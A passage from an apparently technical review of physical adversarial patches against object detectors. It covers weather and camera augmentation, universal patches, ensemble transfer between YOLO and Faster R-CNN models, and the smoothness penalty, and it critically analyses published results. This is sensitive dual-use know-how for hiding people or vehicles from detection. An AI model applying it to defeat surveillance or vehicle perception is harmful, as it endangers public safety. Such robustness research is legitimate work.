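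Training on a wider range of angles can't recover information that the camera doesn't capture. When Lennon and colleagues turned the patch away from the camera, success fell steeply at about 60° and was zero by 70° in almost every case, whatever the training range. Widening that range from 0° to ±60° still raised average success for easy targets from 34% to 52%. Every patch got the same amount of training, 200 batches of 32 images, but a wider range is harder to optimise for, so some of the loss in peak success may come from unfinished optimisation.

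### Cloth warps and noisy gradients

Wu and colleagues trained a patch with thin-plate-spline warps to prepare it for use on clothing. These warps move a few control points at random and bend the rest of the pattern smoothly between them. The patch did worse than their standard one on printed posters, on shirts and in digital images. They attribute this to the patch being harder to optimise, and cite the weak digital result as support.

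That result could have another cause, though. Posters and ordinary digital tests show the patch flat, so even a perfectly optimised patch could do worse there if training it to withstand warps had made it weaker when flat. The failure on shirts is better evidence for their explanation, because the warps were meant to imitate cloth. But random smooth warps may not look much like real folds, so a mismatch between the two could still be the cause. Comparing the two patches on digitally warped images would help settle this, since a patch trained on warps should do better there unless its training fell short.

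Wu and colleagues also trained a patch with no augmentation beyond resizing. On posters it did worse than the standard patch in AP, as expected, but the gap was smaller in success rate, which ignores changes in confidence that don't cross the threshold. The poster photographs varied the distance and the height at which someone held the patch, so training on rotation and shear probably had little chance to help. The result is weak evidence against augmentation in general, but it shows that the benefit can be modest in a fairly narrow test.

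Averaging gradients over $N$ views reduces the noise only from $\sigma$, its level for a single view, to about $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. *The Outline of Deception* uses $N = 4$ as a compromise, because the computation per step grows in proportion to $N$. In the two-pixel example, four views would leave noise twice as large as the mean gradient. More varied transformations usually increase $\sigma$, and they can also shrink the mean gradient, because gradients from conflicting views cancel.

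Small steps average out much of this noise over time, so it mainly slows training. Comparing patches after the same number of steps therefore favours the one trained under easier conditions. More samples per step or longer training should shrink the deficit if noise is the cause, but will not help much if the range of conditions is too wide for one pattern.

### Weather, and two metrics that disagree

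Woo and Lee tested whether simulating weather during training helps a patch hide cars in overhead photographs. They compared training on geometric and colour changes alone with training that also brightened or darkened each image, added snow, rain, fog or autumn colours, or left it unchanged. They measured mAP and the average objectness reduction, which is the average percentage by which the patch lowers a car's objectness score.

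| Patch position | Weather in training | Objectness reduction, normal images (%) | mAP, normal images (%) | Objectness reduction, weather images (%) | mAP, weather images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | No | 72.59 | 5.98 | 64.09 | 7.07 |
| On the roof | Yes | 53.76 | 4.10 | 54.44 | 6.38 |
| Around the car | No | 85.51 | 7.46 | 78.02 | 9.52 |
| Around the car | Yes | 79.37 | 4.93 | 71.80 | 6.57 |
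| On two sides | No | 67.43 | 10.85 | 62.43 | 13.50 |
| On two sides | Yes | 66.46 | 5.54 | 59.36 | 12.28 |

Patches trained for weather perform worse than those trained without it in all six comparisons on objectness reduction, but better in all six on mAP. Woo and Lee conclude that weather training doesn't improve attacks and may weaken them, but only the objectness results support this. They treat objectness reduction as the primary metric because training minimises objectness. They also describe the two metrics as consistent, which is true for comparisons of patched cars with unpatched ones (mAP of 56.22% on normal images) but not for comparisons of the two kinds of training.

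One patch can lower objectness scores more than another on average but hide fewer cars. Suppose ten cars each have an objectness score of 0.9. An uneven patch lowers eight of them to 0.05 and leaves two at 0.9, for an average reduction of 76%. An even patch lowers all ten to 0.4, for an average reduction of 56%. With a detection threshold of 0.5, two cars are still detected with the uneven patch and none with the even patch. The average reduction also increases when the score of an already hidden car falls further, which may do nothing for the attack.

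False detections could also make the metrics diverge, because they lower mAP without affecting the scores of the real cars. Woo and Lee don't publish the spread of scores or the number of false boxes, so it's unclear which explanation is right. If weather training made the patch's effect more even, this would be another case where a patch is weaker at its best but works more widely.

Their reason for preferring objectness reduction is also weaker than it looks. The training loss is the highest objectness score in each image, not the average reduction. If the ten cars were in one image, the even patch would have a loss of 0.4 and the uneven one 0.9, so the loss would reverse the primary metric's ranking.

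Woo and Lee suggest that weather makes gradients less consistent and partly hides the patch. They did not measure gradients, but their settings make their explanation plausible. The darkening effect multiplies lightness by a random factor between 0 and 1, and a factor of 0.1 shrinks the gradient reaching the patch about tenfold. Even without a patch, weather lowered the detector's mAP from 56.22% to 34.15%, so many training images probably contained cars the detector already struggled to find.

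Du and colleagues ran the same comparison earlier, with the same kind of detector on the same street. On the street, their roof patch reduced objectness by 71.2% without weather training and 60.2% with it. In a car park, the reductions were 87.8% and 85.6%. Their patches also did better on AP when trained without weather. Both studies found that weather training made patches less effective at reducing objectness, but their AP results disagree, and neither reports how much results vary between training runs. Du and colleagues printed only patches trained without weather, and Woo and Lee take their physical results from that study, so the effect of weather training on printed patches remains unknown.

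### More faithful models of cloth, space and cameras

If mismatch is the problem, a more accurate model of the real conditions should help more than a wider range. *DAP* tries this for clothing. Its crease model picks a random point and direction, which define a line across the patch, and shifts pixels along that direction. A pixel at distance $d$ from the line moves by the full shift multiplied by

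$$m = 1 - \frac{d^2}{w^2 + h^2},$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the patch's width and height. For a crease through the middle of a square patch, $m$ never drops below 0.75, so most of the pattern moves together. The result is a gentle distortion, and unlike a deep fold it doesn't hide any strip of the patch.

Adding creases and other distortions to the test images raised a small YOLOv3 model's mAP from 6.54% to 15.44% against *DAP*'s patch, and from 10.02% to 69.20% against an earlier patch made with an image generator. Only *DAP*'s patch was trained with this crease model, but the two methods also differ in other ways. The ablation study removes individual loss terms but not the creases, so it can't show how much training with creases contributed.

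*DAP* also reports that generator-based patches became weaker when they had to withstand noise, rotation and creases together. mAP rose from 23.43% to 29.82% under a tight limit on the generator, and from 13.21% to 21.53% under a loose one. *DAP* attributes this to the generator's limited range of patterns, but that explanation doesn't fit very well with the slightly larger rise under the loose limit (8.3 percentage points, compared with 6.4).

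Three-dimensional models can represent changes that a flat warp can't. *UV-Attack* (2025) uses a learned 3D model of a moving person, and argues that basic 2D transformations and static 3D models can't capture how clothes and poses change together. Yuan and Zhang's reconstructed 3D scenes predicted the overall success rate of printed patches to within 0.7 percentage points, much closer than their simulation with warped, pasted patches. They used the scenes only to test finished patches, so whether training in them would produce stronger patches is an open question.

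Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, attribute part of their patch's physical robustness to geometric and lighting augmentation, but their ablation never removes it. They did test removing a step that blanks out a random part of the patch during training, and mAP rose by only 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points on three detectors in digital tests.

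The clearest evidence that a better model can help comes from modelling the camera. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) reports that earlier researchers assumed a camera's optics, sensor and processing software preserve the adversarial pattern. The paper used small differences between cameras to build attacks on individual camera types. Wei and colleagues instead wanted a patch that works on any camera. Conventional processing software isn't differentiable, so they trained a neural network on 2,270 pairs of images to imitate it, with six adjustable settings for colour, tone and noise removal. They then trained the patch by alternating 20 steps that strengthened it with 20 steps that changed the camera settings to weaken it.

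They printed three versions of the patch and took 120 photographs of each with six cameras:

| Training | Photographs in which the person was hidden | Lowest and highest rate for a single camera |
|---|---|---|
| No camera model | 84 of 120 | 55% to 85% |
| Camera model, settings not chosen to weaken the patch | 82 of 120 | 50% to 80% |
| Camera model, settings chosen to weaken the patch | 115 of 120 | 90% to 100% |

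Adding the camera model made no clear difference by itself. The patch improved when it was trained on the camera settings that weakened it most. This experiment physically tested worst-case training on a flat printed patch, but it varied camera settings, not viewpoints. It used one patch of each kind, so some of the difference could be due to chance variation between training runs.

It is less clear why the method works. In digital tests by Wei and colleagues, all four simulated camera settings raised their patch's success rate, from 54.4% to between 57.4% and 73.8%, even though they argue that camera processing weakens patches. The rate for a patch of random noise also rose, from 7.3% to between 8.5% and 14.9%, so the simulated processing seems to have made people somewhat harder to detect regardless of what they wore.

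## How can one patch work on scenes, objects and models it was not trained on?

Training over varied views, lighting and camera settings can still leave a patch tied to one scene. A universal patch also has to work on images that the attacker has never seen, so its objective averages over scenes as well as transformations:

$$\min_{P}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\big[L(R_t(x,P))\big],$$

where $X$ is a distribution of images. Robustness to transformation concerns $t$, for example the same person seen from another angle. Universality concerns $x$, such as a different person against a different background. Transfer between models concerns $L$, because the loss contains the network that the attacker trained against. The printed turtle that Athalye and colleagues made was robust to changes of view but not universal, since its pattern fitted one object.

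An attacker can generate unlimited transformations and collect thousands of photographs, but usually trains a patch on only one to three models. These are a poor sample of the models the patch might be used against, so patches tend to transfer less reliably to new models than to new scenes.

Universality has a price. No universal patch can beat, on any given image, the best patch for that image alone, so

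$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\min_{P} L(x,P)\Big] \;\le\; \min_{P}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(x,P)\big].$$

The difference between the two sides is how much effectiveness the attacker loses by using one patch everywhere. Training on too few images reduces effectiveness further, because the patch can then rely on details that new images lack.

### From universal noise to a universal patch

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for one faint noise pattern $v$ that would change a classifier's answer on most photographs. They required

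$$\|v\|_p \le \xi \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x}\big(k(x+v)\neq k(x)\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $k(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, ξ limits the strength of the noise, and δ is the share of images that may escape. In one set of tests no pixel value could change by more than 10 on a scale of about 0 to 255.

Their algorithm goes through the training images one at a time. When the current pattern doesn't fool the classifier on an image, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would push the image across the classifier's decision boundary, adds that change to the pattern, and scales or clips the total back to the allowed strength. It repeats the pass until the pattern fools the classifier on enough of the images.

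With 10,000 training images, ten for each class, the patterns fooled six classifiers on 77.8% to 93.7% of 50,000 new images. Each classifier's rate was within two percentage points of its rate on the training images, so overfitting was not a problem. With only 500 training images, the pattern for the GoogLeNet classifier fooled it on a little over 30% of new images, compared with 78.9% with the full set. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues find even the lower figure striking, because 500 images is less than one for each class.

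The researchers counted any wrong answer as a success in these tests, which made the task easier. Most of the altered images received one of a few dominant labels, and the researchers suspect that these labels occupy large regions of the space of possible images. An attacker who wants one particular label can't rely on images falling into these regions.

Brown and colleagues did want a particular label, and wanted to print the result. They replaced the faint noise with a patch of unlimited contrast and trained it with

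$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T,\;l\sim \Lambda}\big[\log \Pr(\hat{y}\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big].$$

The function $A$ transforms the patch $p$ by $t$ and pastes it into image $x$ at location $l$, and $\hat{y}$ is the chosen label, such as "toaster". The location is drawn from a distribution Λ, so the patch has to work anywhere in the picture. Brown and colleagues think universality comes from the way people build classification tasks. A photograph may show several things but has only one correct label, so the network has to respond to the most salient one, and the patch can be more salient than any real object.

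The experiment used five classifiers and compared patches trained and tested on one classifier, patches trained on all five together, and patches trained on four and tested on the fifth. A photograph of a toaster served as the control. Each patch size was tested on 400 randomly chosen images, with the patch pasted at a random position in each. At this sample size, a measured success rate of 50% has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points.

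A universal, targeted patch for an unseen classifier had to be much larger than an attack made for one image. Brown and colleagues cite an earlier attack that fooled a classifier on most images by changing one of their 32 by 32 pixels, or 0.1% of each image. But that attack could aim for any wrong label, was made with access to the model and used tiny images, so the comparison can't show how much of the extra size is due to universality alone.

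*CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for detectors that combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one. Earlier attacks optimised a patch's shape on a single pair of images, and a patch that hid one vehicle failed on a different vehicle in another scene. Long and colleagues trained on whole datasets, adding crops at several scales and a new collection of over 2,000 image pairs. Without these additions, their patch's success rate against the detector YOLOv5 fell from 69.2% to 55.9% in visible light and from 73.8% to 59.8% in infrared. This is better evidence that more varied training data helps than a comparison with the earlier attacks, which differ in many other ways.

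### How the detector loss divides effort between images

A detector attack has to average over images and also decide how much each candidate box should count within an image. In symbols, the maximum loss that Thys and colleagues use and the squared hinge that Wu and colleagues use are

$$L_{\max} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\max_i\, p_i\Big], \qquad L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\Big[\sum_i \max(s_i+1,\,0)^2\Big].$$

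Here $p_i$ is candidate $i$'s objectness as a probability and $s_i$ is its raw score. Suppose four candidates have raw scores of 3, 2.5, 0 and −4. The derivative of the squared hinge is $2(s_i+1)$ for scores above −1 and zero otherwise, so the four candidates affect the patch update with weights of 8, 7, 2 and 0. Under the maximum loss, only the first candidate affects the update.

The losses also weight images differently. Once a patch pushes every candidate in an image below −1, that image adds nothing to the squared hinge, and further updates focus on images where the detector still finds someone. The maximum loss keeps falling as the patch lowers scores for people who are already hidden. At a detection threshold of 0.4, lowering the top score in one image from 0.3 to 0.1 reduces the loss as much as lowering it in another from 0.5 to 0.3, although only the second change hides anyone.

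Another problem with a loss based on probabilities is that it gets little gradient from the people detected most confidently. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its raw score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. The squared hinge gets its largest gradient from these people.

The simpler loss still produced a universal patch. On test images of people it had never covered in training, Thys and colleagues measured recall, the share of people that the detector still finds:

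| Patch on the person | Recall of YOLOv2 (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| Random noise | 87.14 |
| Trained to lower the class score | 77.58 |
| Trained to lower objectness × class score | 39.31 |
| Trained to lower objectness | 26.46 |

Recall without a patch is 100% because the detector's own boxes served as the correct answers. When the best patch failed, it was usually off-centre on the person. Training had always placed it at the centre of the box, so it worked on new people but not in new positions. Brown and colleagues avoided this limit by averaging over patch locations.

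*DOEPatch* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest thing to a comparison of losses. Its loss adds up the confidence of every "person" candidate that scores above 0.4. Tan and colleagues trained one patch with this loss on the same model (YOLOv2) and dataset as Thys and colleagues. On YOLOv2 itself, the patch by Thys and colleagues was slightly stronger, lowering AP to 12.59% compared with 15.02%. On four other detectors, the patch by Tan and colleagues was stronger each time, most clearly on YOLOv4, where it lowered AP to 49.49% compared with 65.46%. Suppressing many boxes may therefore help a patch transfer, but Tan and colleagues also trained with blur and simulated cloth folds, which could also explain the difference.

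Some newer losses attack more of the detector's output. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines the mean confidence of the person boxes with two overlap terms. The first penalises confident boxes that overlap the real person, and the second penalises pairs of confident boxes that overlap each other. The second term is meant to make non-maximum suppression delete more boxes, but it seems more likely to do the opposite, because non-maximum suppression deletes overlapping boxes and minimising the term pushes boxes apart. The term also shrinks when the boxes lose confidence, which may be how it helps.

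Losses that include the class score can tie a patch to a particular detector's list of classes. Thys and colleagues warned that a patch that passes for a teddy bear will transfer poorly to detectors trained without teddy bears. An experiment by Zhu and colleagues fits this warning. They trained a patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and kept a third detector, SSD, for testing. Removing the class term made the patch weaker on Faster R-CNN, where mAP rose from 29.27% to 34.23%, but slightly stronger on SSD, where mAP fell from 32.08% to 30.29%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that removing the class term weakens the attack, which is true of their Faster R-CNN result but not of their SSD result.

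### Other classes and other datasets

Objectness isn't tied to any class, so a patch that suppresses it could hide things other than people. Besides their person patch, Wu and colleagues trained patches on horses and buses, and pasted each one onto objects from all 20 classes of Pascal VOC, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives the detector's AP in per cent, with an average computed here from their per-class results.

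| Patch | Average of 20 classes | People | Horses | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 82.9 |
| Plain grey | 18.0 | 35.8 | 22.7 | 26.9 |
| Trained on horses | 15.9 | 16.0 | 27.9 | 26.4 |
| Trained on buses | 14.5 | 16.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Trained on people | 5.3 | 5.5 | 8.3 | 13.5 |

The person patch had a larger effect than plain grey on every class, so its pattern transfers. But plain grey alone produces about 80% of the average drop.

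The horse and bus patches did less well. The horse patch beat the grey patch on only 10 of the 20 classes and did worse than it on horses. The person patch hid horses and buses better than the patches trained for them. Wu and colleagues suggest that the person patch transfers well because people appear alongside most other classes. Another possible reason is that COCO, the large photo collection they trained on, has far more pictures of people than of horses or buses, so the person patch could learn from more varied examples.

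Wu and colleagues also tested their COCO patches on photographs of people from Pascal VOC and from INRIA, a smaller pedestrian dataset. The patches still worked, including on detectors trained on VOC. Patches trained on several detectors did best, but the test favoured them over patches trained only on YOLO, because both detectors tested were versions of Faster R-CNN and every multi-detector patch had been trained on a version of Faster R-CNN.

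Long and colleagues trained a patch on two vehicle datasets and found that it worked as well on two others. Against YOLOv5, it succeeded on 66.7% and 71.5% of objects in the training datasets, and on 68.5% and 73.1% in the others. Random patches were also somewhat more successful on the new datasets than on one of the training datasets, which suggests that some datasets are easier to attack.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested a change of scene more directly, by cutting out people wearing adversarial patterns and placing them on new backgrounds. The best pattern still lowered AP by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The cut-outs had hard edges that probably made the people easier to detect, so the test may understate how well the patterns work on new backgrounds.

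### Moving to another detector

Wu and colleagues tested each patch on all four detectors: YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN, called C4 and FPN. C4 detects objects in a feature map of a single resolution, while FPN uses feature maps of several resolutions. The table gives AP in per cent for patches pasted into images.

| Patch trained on | C4 | FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
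| C4 | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| FPN | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| YOLOv2 and FPN | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |
| YOLOv2 and retrained FPN | 19.7 | 23.3 | 14.9 | 36.3 |
| YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and retrained FPN | 21.1 | 24.2 | 13.4 | 29.8 |
| Plain grey | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| No patch | 78.7 | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |

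Patches transfer better between some detectors than others. The YOLOv2 patch works well on both versions of Faster R-CNN, but the C4 patch lowers AP on YOLOv3 only 8 points more than plain grey does. Surprisingly, the YOLOv2 patch was stronger on both versions of Faster R-CNN than the patches trained on them. The best possible patch for a detector would be at least as strong as any patch made for another, so either training on Faster R-CNN didn't find the best patch, or the training conditions differed too much from the test. The conditions did differ. Wu and colleagues trained on images with a shortest side of 250 pixels, because the low resolution gave stronger attacks, and tested at 800.

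They also retrained each detector from scratch, which keeps the architecture but changes the weights. The YOLOv2 patch was even stronger against the retrained YOLOv2, lowering AP to 7.5%. The YOLOv3 patch was much weaker against the retrained YOLOv3, where AP was 36.1%, compared with 17.8% on the original. An attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights can therefore do very well or only moderately well.

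In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, by contrast, Thys and colleagues report that their YOLOv2 patches do not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* found a similar result when it compared their patch with two patches built from superpixels, which are small regions of uniform colour. All three patches were trained on YOLOv2. The table gives AP in per cent. Every detector scores 100% without a patch because its own predictions are used as the correct answers.

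| Detector | Random noise | Thys and colleagues | Superpixel patch 1 | Superpixel patch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 (used in training) | 92.23 | 24.97 | 22.23 | 16.28 |
| YOLOv5n | 91.89 | 34.55 | 27.47 | 33.91 |
| YOLOv5s | 93.75 | 33.25 | 37.73 | 44.20 |
| YOLOv5m | 96.69 | 74.14 | 62.36 | 66.48 |
| YOLOv5l | 86.45 | 75.29 | 67.70 | 69.14 |
| YOLOv5x | 88.40 | 80.65 | 78.26 | 77.83 |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.54 | 72.55 | 68.86 | 71.11 |
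| DETR | 77.68 | 51.22 | 48.89 | 50.61 |

The YOLOv5 models range in size from n, the smallest, to x, the largest. All three patches worked well on the two smallest models but only slightly better than noise on the largest, so a claim that a patch "transfers to YOLOv5" is not very informative without the model size. DETR, a transformer-based detector, looks more vulnerable than Faster R-CNN, but noise also reduces its performance more. Superpixel patch 2 was clearly the strongest on YOLOv2, the training model, but patch 1 beat it on six of the seven other detectors, so a patch's strength on the model it was trained on is evidently a poor guide to how well it transfers.

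Training images probably explain part of the disagreement with Wu and colleagues, who trained on 10,000 varied COCO photographs. Thys and colleagues used INRIA, which has 614 training images, nearly all of upright pedestrians. Wu and colleagues also trained a YOLOv2 patch on INRIA. On printed posters, it worked well against YOLOv2 but transferred less well to other detectors than their COCO patch did. More varied scenes may therefore help a patch transfer between models as well as between images, but COCO is also larger than INRIA, so this comparison can't separate the effect of variety from that of size.

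### Training on several models at once

If a patch has to fool several detectors at once, it can't depend on the quirks of any one of them. That is the idea behind ensemble training. The attacker passes each patched image through $K$ frozen models and minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

$$\min_{P}\; \sum_{m=1}^{K} w_m\, \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[L_m(R_t(x,P))\big].$$

Wu and colleagues sum their squared hinge loss over all the detectors, so each extra model adds another forward and backward pass to every training step.

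Wu and colleagues tested patches trained on single models and on ensembles against eight detectors, counting the retrained copies. The YOLOv2 patch was the strongest on five detectors, an ensemble patch on two and the YOLOv3 patch on one. An ensemble that included YOLOv3 lowered AP on YOLOv3 to 29.8%, but the YOLOv2 patch lowered it to 18.1% without having trained on that model. Ensembles did better than training on Faster R-CNN alone, so they may be the safer choice for an attacker who doesn't know which single model would make the best source.

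Tan and colleagues compared their patches more systematically, on two detectors that they had not used to train any of them. All numbers are average precision (AP) in per cent.

| Patch trained on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN (VGG) | YOLOv4 (unseen) | Faster R-CNN (ResNet, unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 80.68 | 87.00 | 91.04 | 94.60 | 90.53 |
| Random noise | 76.85 | 85.95 | 87.32 | 91.67 | 83.37 |
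| YOLOv2 | 15.02 | 59.73 | 61.06 | 49.49 | 73.83 |
| YOLOv3 | 65.99 | 32.89 | 85.70 | 84.97 | 85.82 |
| Faster R-CNN (VGG) | 75.56 | 80.28 | 50.97 | 86.61 | 78.16 |
| YOLOv2 and YOLOv3 | 13.19 | 29.20 | 60.91 | 44.05 | 71.98 |
| YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | 59.64 | 45.09 | 47.10 | 74.23 | 73.48 |
| All three | 27.90 | 45.35 | 46.23 | 70.85 | 74.95 |

Training on both YOLO models gave a patch that was stronger than either single-model patch on all five detectors. Adding Faster R-CNN to the pair made the patch stronger against the Faster R-CNN model used in training, but not against the unseen one. It also made transfer to YOLOv4 much worse, with AP rising from 44.05% to 70.85%. The more diverse ensemble seems to have split the patch's limited capacity between conflicting objectives without producing a patch that exploits a weakness shared by all detectors.

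Here, as in Wu and colleagues' study, patches trained on YOLOv2 transferred better to other models than patches trained on any other single model. YOLOv2 predicts from one coarse grid, which might favour large shapes that other networks also respond to, but neither study tests this.

The weights $w_m$ can determine whether an ensemble works. When Tan and colleagues weighted YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN equally, the patch was effectively trained against Faster R-CNN alone. AP was 50.29% on Faster R-CNN but 82.66% on YOLOv3, only about 3 points below the AP with a random-noise patch. Raising YOLOv3's share to 95% reversed the imbalance, giving 40.25% on YOLOv3 and 76.45% on Faster R-CNN. At 90%, the patch was mediocre on both. This is probably because the loss sums scores over all confident boxes, so a detector that produces more of them can dominate at equal weights.

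The remedy applies the min-max objective that Wang, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019 to detectors instead of transformations, shifting weight towards the detector that the patch fools least. The resulting patch reached 45.09% on YOLOv3 and 47.10% on Faster R-CNN. Equal weights had already worked fairly well for the two YOLO models, which are more alike, and adaptive weights lowered AP only from 15.62% to 13.19% on YOLOv2 and from 36.27% to 29.20% on YOLOv3.

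Zhu and colleagues also adapt the weights, but in the opposite direction. To stop models with large losses from dominating, they subtract a small multiple of each model's loss from its weight, so the models that the patch fools least count for less. Taken far enough, this would concentrate the training on whichever detector is easiest to fool. But the step size is small, and switching off the adaptive weights raised mAP by only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points, so in practice their ensemble is close to one with equal weights.

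They also tried every pair from YOLOv5, SSD and Faster R-CNN, which gives a clean test on the detector left out:

| Detector left out of training | mAP with the ensemble patch (%) | mAP with plain grey (%) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.15 | 58.89 |
| SSD | 32.08 | 56.89 |
| Faster R-CNN | 33.87 | 46.95 |

The patches lowered mAP on detectors they weren't trained on by much more than covering the object would, though the effect was smaller on Faster R-CNN. The patch trained without YOLOv5 lowered YOLOv5's mAP further than the patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD, which left it at 33.09%. Zhu and colleagues rank their ensembles by average mAP over all three detectors. This average includes both detectors used in training and detectors left out, so it doesn't measure transfer alone.

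### Newer detectors

Most of the detectors in these experiments are several years old. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* tested patterns in five colour palettes on a range of newer YOLO models. The patterns lowered AP by about 0.37 on average compared with non-adversarial reference patterns. AP fell least for YOLOv9e (0.18) and YOLOv12n (0.27). YOLOv9e is a large model and YOLOv12n is a very small one, so size can't be the only thing that protects a detector.

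*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested patches on 21 detectors from the YOLOv9 to YOLOv12 families. Some were second-order patches, which were trained against detectors hardened against first-order patches. In one training scheme, these did significantly more damage to ordinary, unhardened detectors than first-order patches did. Further rounds of hardening didn't steadily increase the damage, possibly because a repeatedly hardened detector responds less and less like an ordinary one.

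For detectors that combine visible and infrared images, success rates vary more with the detector under attack than with the one used in training. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026), a patch trained on YOLOv8 succeeded 88.86% of the time on YOLOv8, 90.61% on the detector C2Former and 59.26% on the detector COMO. A patch trained on C2Former also did much worse on COMO, at 63.95%. C2Former was easy to fool with every patch, including one trained on COMO, which succeeded 86.96% of the time. A high transfer rate can therefore be due to an easily fooled detector as much as to a patch that generalizes well.

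Long and colleagues found a more regular pattern among four detectors of this kind. Patches had success rates of 57.5% to 70.4% on the detector used to train them and 45.2% to 57.4% on the others, compared with 2.4% to 11.2% for random patches. The researchers had fine-tuned all four detectors on the same vehicle datasets they used to make the patches, so the detectors may share more weaknesses with each other than with a system unknown to the attacker.

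Transfer from classifiers to detectors is even harder. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) pasted patches made for image classifiers into COCO photographs, and the mAP of a Faster R-CNN model fell only from 36.88% to 33.62%. With added image noise, it fell to 20.89%, which the paper presents as evidence that the combined attack transfers. But the comparison doesn't include noise alone, so the noise may have caused most of the drop by itself.

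## What does the smoothness penalty do?

The total variation (TV) penalty makes a patch smooth, while the attack loss makes it robust to new views, scenes and models. The penalty adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for a noisy pattern and zero for a patch of one flat colour. According to *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), Sharif and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work by Mahendran and Vedaldi, and many later attacks have kept it.

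### The formulas, and which way they push

Let $v_{i,j} = p_{i+1,j}-p_{i,j}$ be the difference between a pixel and the one below it, and $h_{i,j} = p_{i,j+1}-p_{i,j}$ the difference between that pixel and the one to its right. The common forms of TV are

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{abs}}=\sum_{i,j}\big(|v_{i,j}|+|h_{i,j}|\big),\qquad \mathrm{TV}_{\text{root}}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{v_{i,j}^2+h_{i,j}^2},\qquad \mathrm{TV}_{\text{sq}}=\sum_{i,j}\big(v_{i,j}^2+h_{i,j}^2\big).$$

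*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), which attacks stop-sign detection, uses absolute differences, and so do Zhu and colleagues. *DAP* uses the root form. *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2021) uses squared differences in an attack that adds noise to pictures so that software misjudges where a person is looking. Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, compare each pixel with all eight pixels around it.

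Some papers also divide the sum by the number of pixels. For a 300 by 300 patch, this reduces TV by a factor of 90,000, so a TV weight is hard to interpret without the formula.

The gradient shows which way the penalty pushes. Under absolute differences, a pixel $p$ with neighbours $q_1,\dots,q_4$ has the gradient

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{abs}}}{\partial p}=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\operatorname{sign}(p-q_k).$$

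A bright speck with four darker neighbours has a gradient of 4, so each descent step darkens it. The push is equally strong whether the speck is slightly brighter than its surroundings or much brighter. A pixel with two brighter and two darker neighbours gets no push. Under squares, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{TV}_{\text{sq}}}{\partial p}=2\sum_{k=1}^{4}(p-q_k)=8\,(p-\bar q),$$

where $\bar q$ is the mean of the four neighbours. The pixel moves towards that mean, and the push grows with the distance.

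The two formulas treat edges differently. If a row of pixels goes from black (0) to white (1) in a single jump, the jump adds 1 to TV under either formula. If the same change takes ten steps of 0.1, it still adds 1 under absolute differences but only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 under squares. Squares therefore favour blurred edges, while absolute differences penalise sharp and blurred edges equally, which fits the remark in *The Outline of Deception* that absolute differences preserve edges better. Absolute differences heavily penalise going back and forth between values. For example, the row 0, 1, 0, 1 adds 3, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1 adds only 1.

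### A checkerboard seen from farther away

Compare two black-and-white patterns on a 4 by 4 grid, a one-pixel checkerboard and a checkerboard of 2 by 2 blocks:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\\1&0&1&0\\0&1&0&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each grid has eight black and eight white pixels, with 24 pairs of neighbours, 12 across and 12 down. In the one-pixel checkerboard, every pair differs by 1, so its TV under absolute differences is 24. In the block pattern, only the 8 pairs that cross a middle line differ, so its TV is 8.

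A camera twice as far away records roughly one value for each 2 by 2 block. Averaging turns the one-pixel checkerboard into flat grey, with 0.5 everywhere, and nothing of the pattern is left for a model to react to. The block pattern becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which still has full contrast.

In general, a checkerboard with blocks of side $b$ on an $n$ by $n$ grid has

$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{abs}} = 2n\left(\frac{n}{b}-1\right),$$

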